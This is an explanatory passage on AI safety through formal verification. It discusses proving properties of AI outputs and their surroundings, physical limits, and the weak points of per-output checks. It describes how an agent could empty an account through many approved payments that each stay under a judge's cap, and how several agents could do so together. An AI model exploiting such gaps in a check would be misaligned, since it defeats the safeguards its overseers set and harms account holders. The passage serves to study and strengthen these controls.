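For the most capable systems, it is more realistic to prove things about the network's outputs or the system around it than about the network itself. The clearest success so far is AI-written proofs about software. Nobody has proved anything important about Claude's own parameters, but its proofs about cryptographic code can be trusted as far as the checker and the specification can.

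This works when someone can state what a good output is and an output can come with evidence that it is good. It suits programs, circuit designs, mathematical proofs and many schedules, but not most advice or conversation, because nobody has a formal test for whether an answer is wise, fair or manipulative.

Proofs about an AI system's surroundings do not require judging every output. Engineers can try to prove that the system cannot reach certain files, send more than a certain amount of data, or operate a machine outside its limits. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes physical limits on the speed, force and reach of robots, which would hold whatever the software did. A circuit breaker works this way, since it responds to the electric current and not to anything the AI system says. Such limits can stop a robot arm from hitting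 someone, but they cannot prevent a harmful message from appearing on a screen.

Checks on single outputs can also miss harm that builds up. Suppose a judge lets an AI agent make any payment under 1,000 euros. The agent can empty an account of a million euros with 1,001 approved payments. A judge that keeps a running total would prevent this, but its author has to think of including one. Several agents that share an account can also empty it while each stays within its own limit.

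The substitute output can also cause harm. Turning off the tank's pump is safe, but a ventilator that stops whenever the judge rejects a setting could kill the patient. A safe substitute may have to be a complete backup controller with its own proof, and for many tasks nobody has one. If the network's proposals keep failing the check, the whole system is only as capable as its backup.

Finally, these proofs do not establish what the network is trying to do. This hardly matters for a pump behind a sound check, but it matters much more for an assistant that gives medical and political advice to millions of people. The proofs may show that the assistant cannot leave its server or read private files, but any harm it did would come from advice it was allowed to give.
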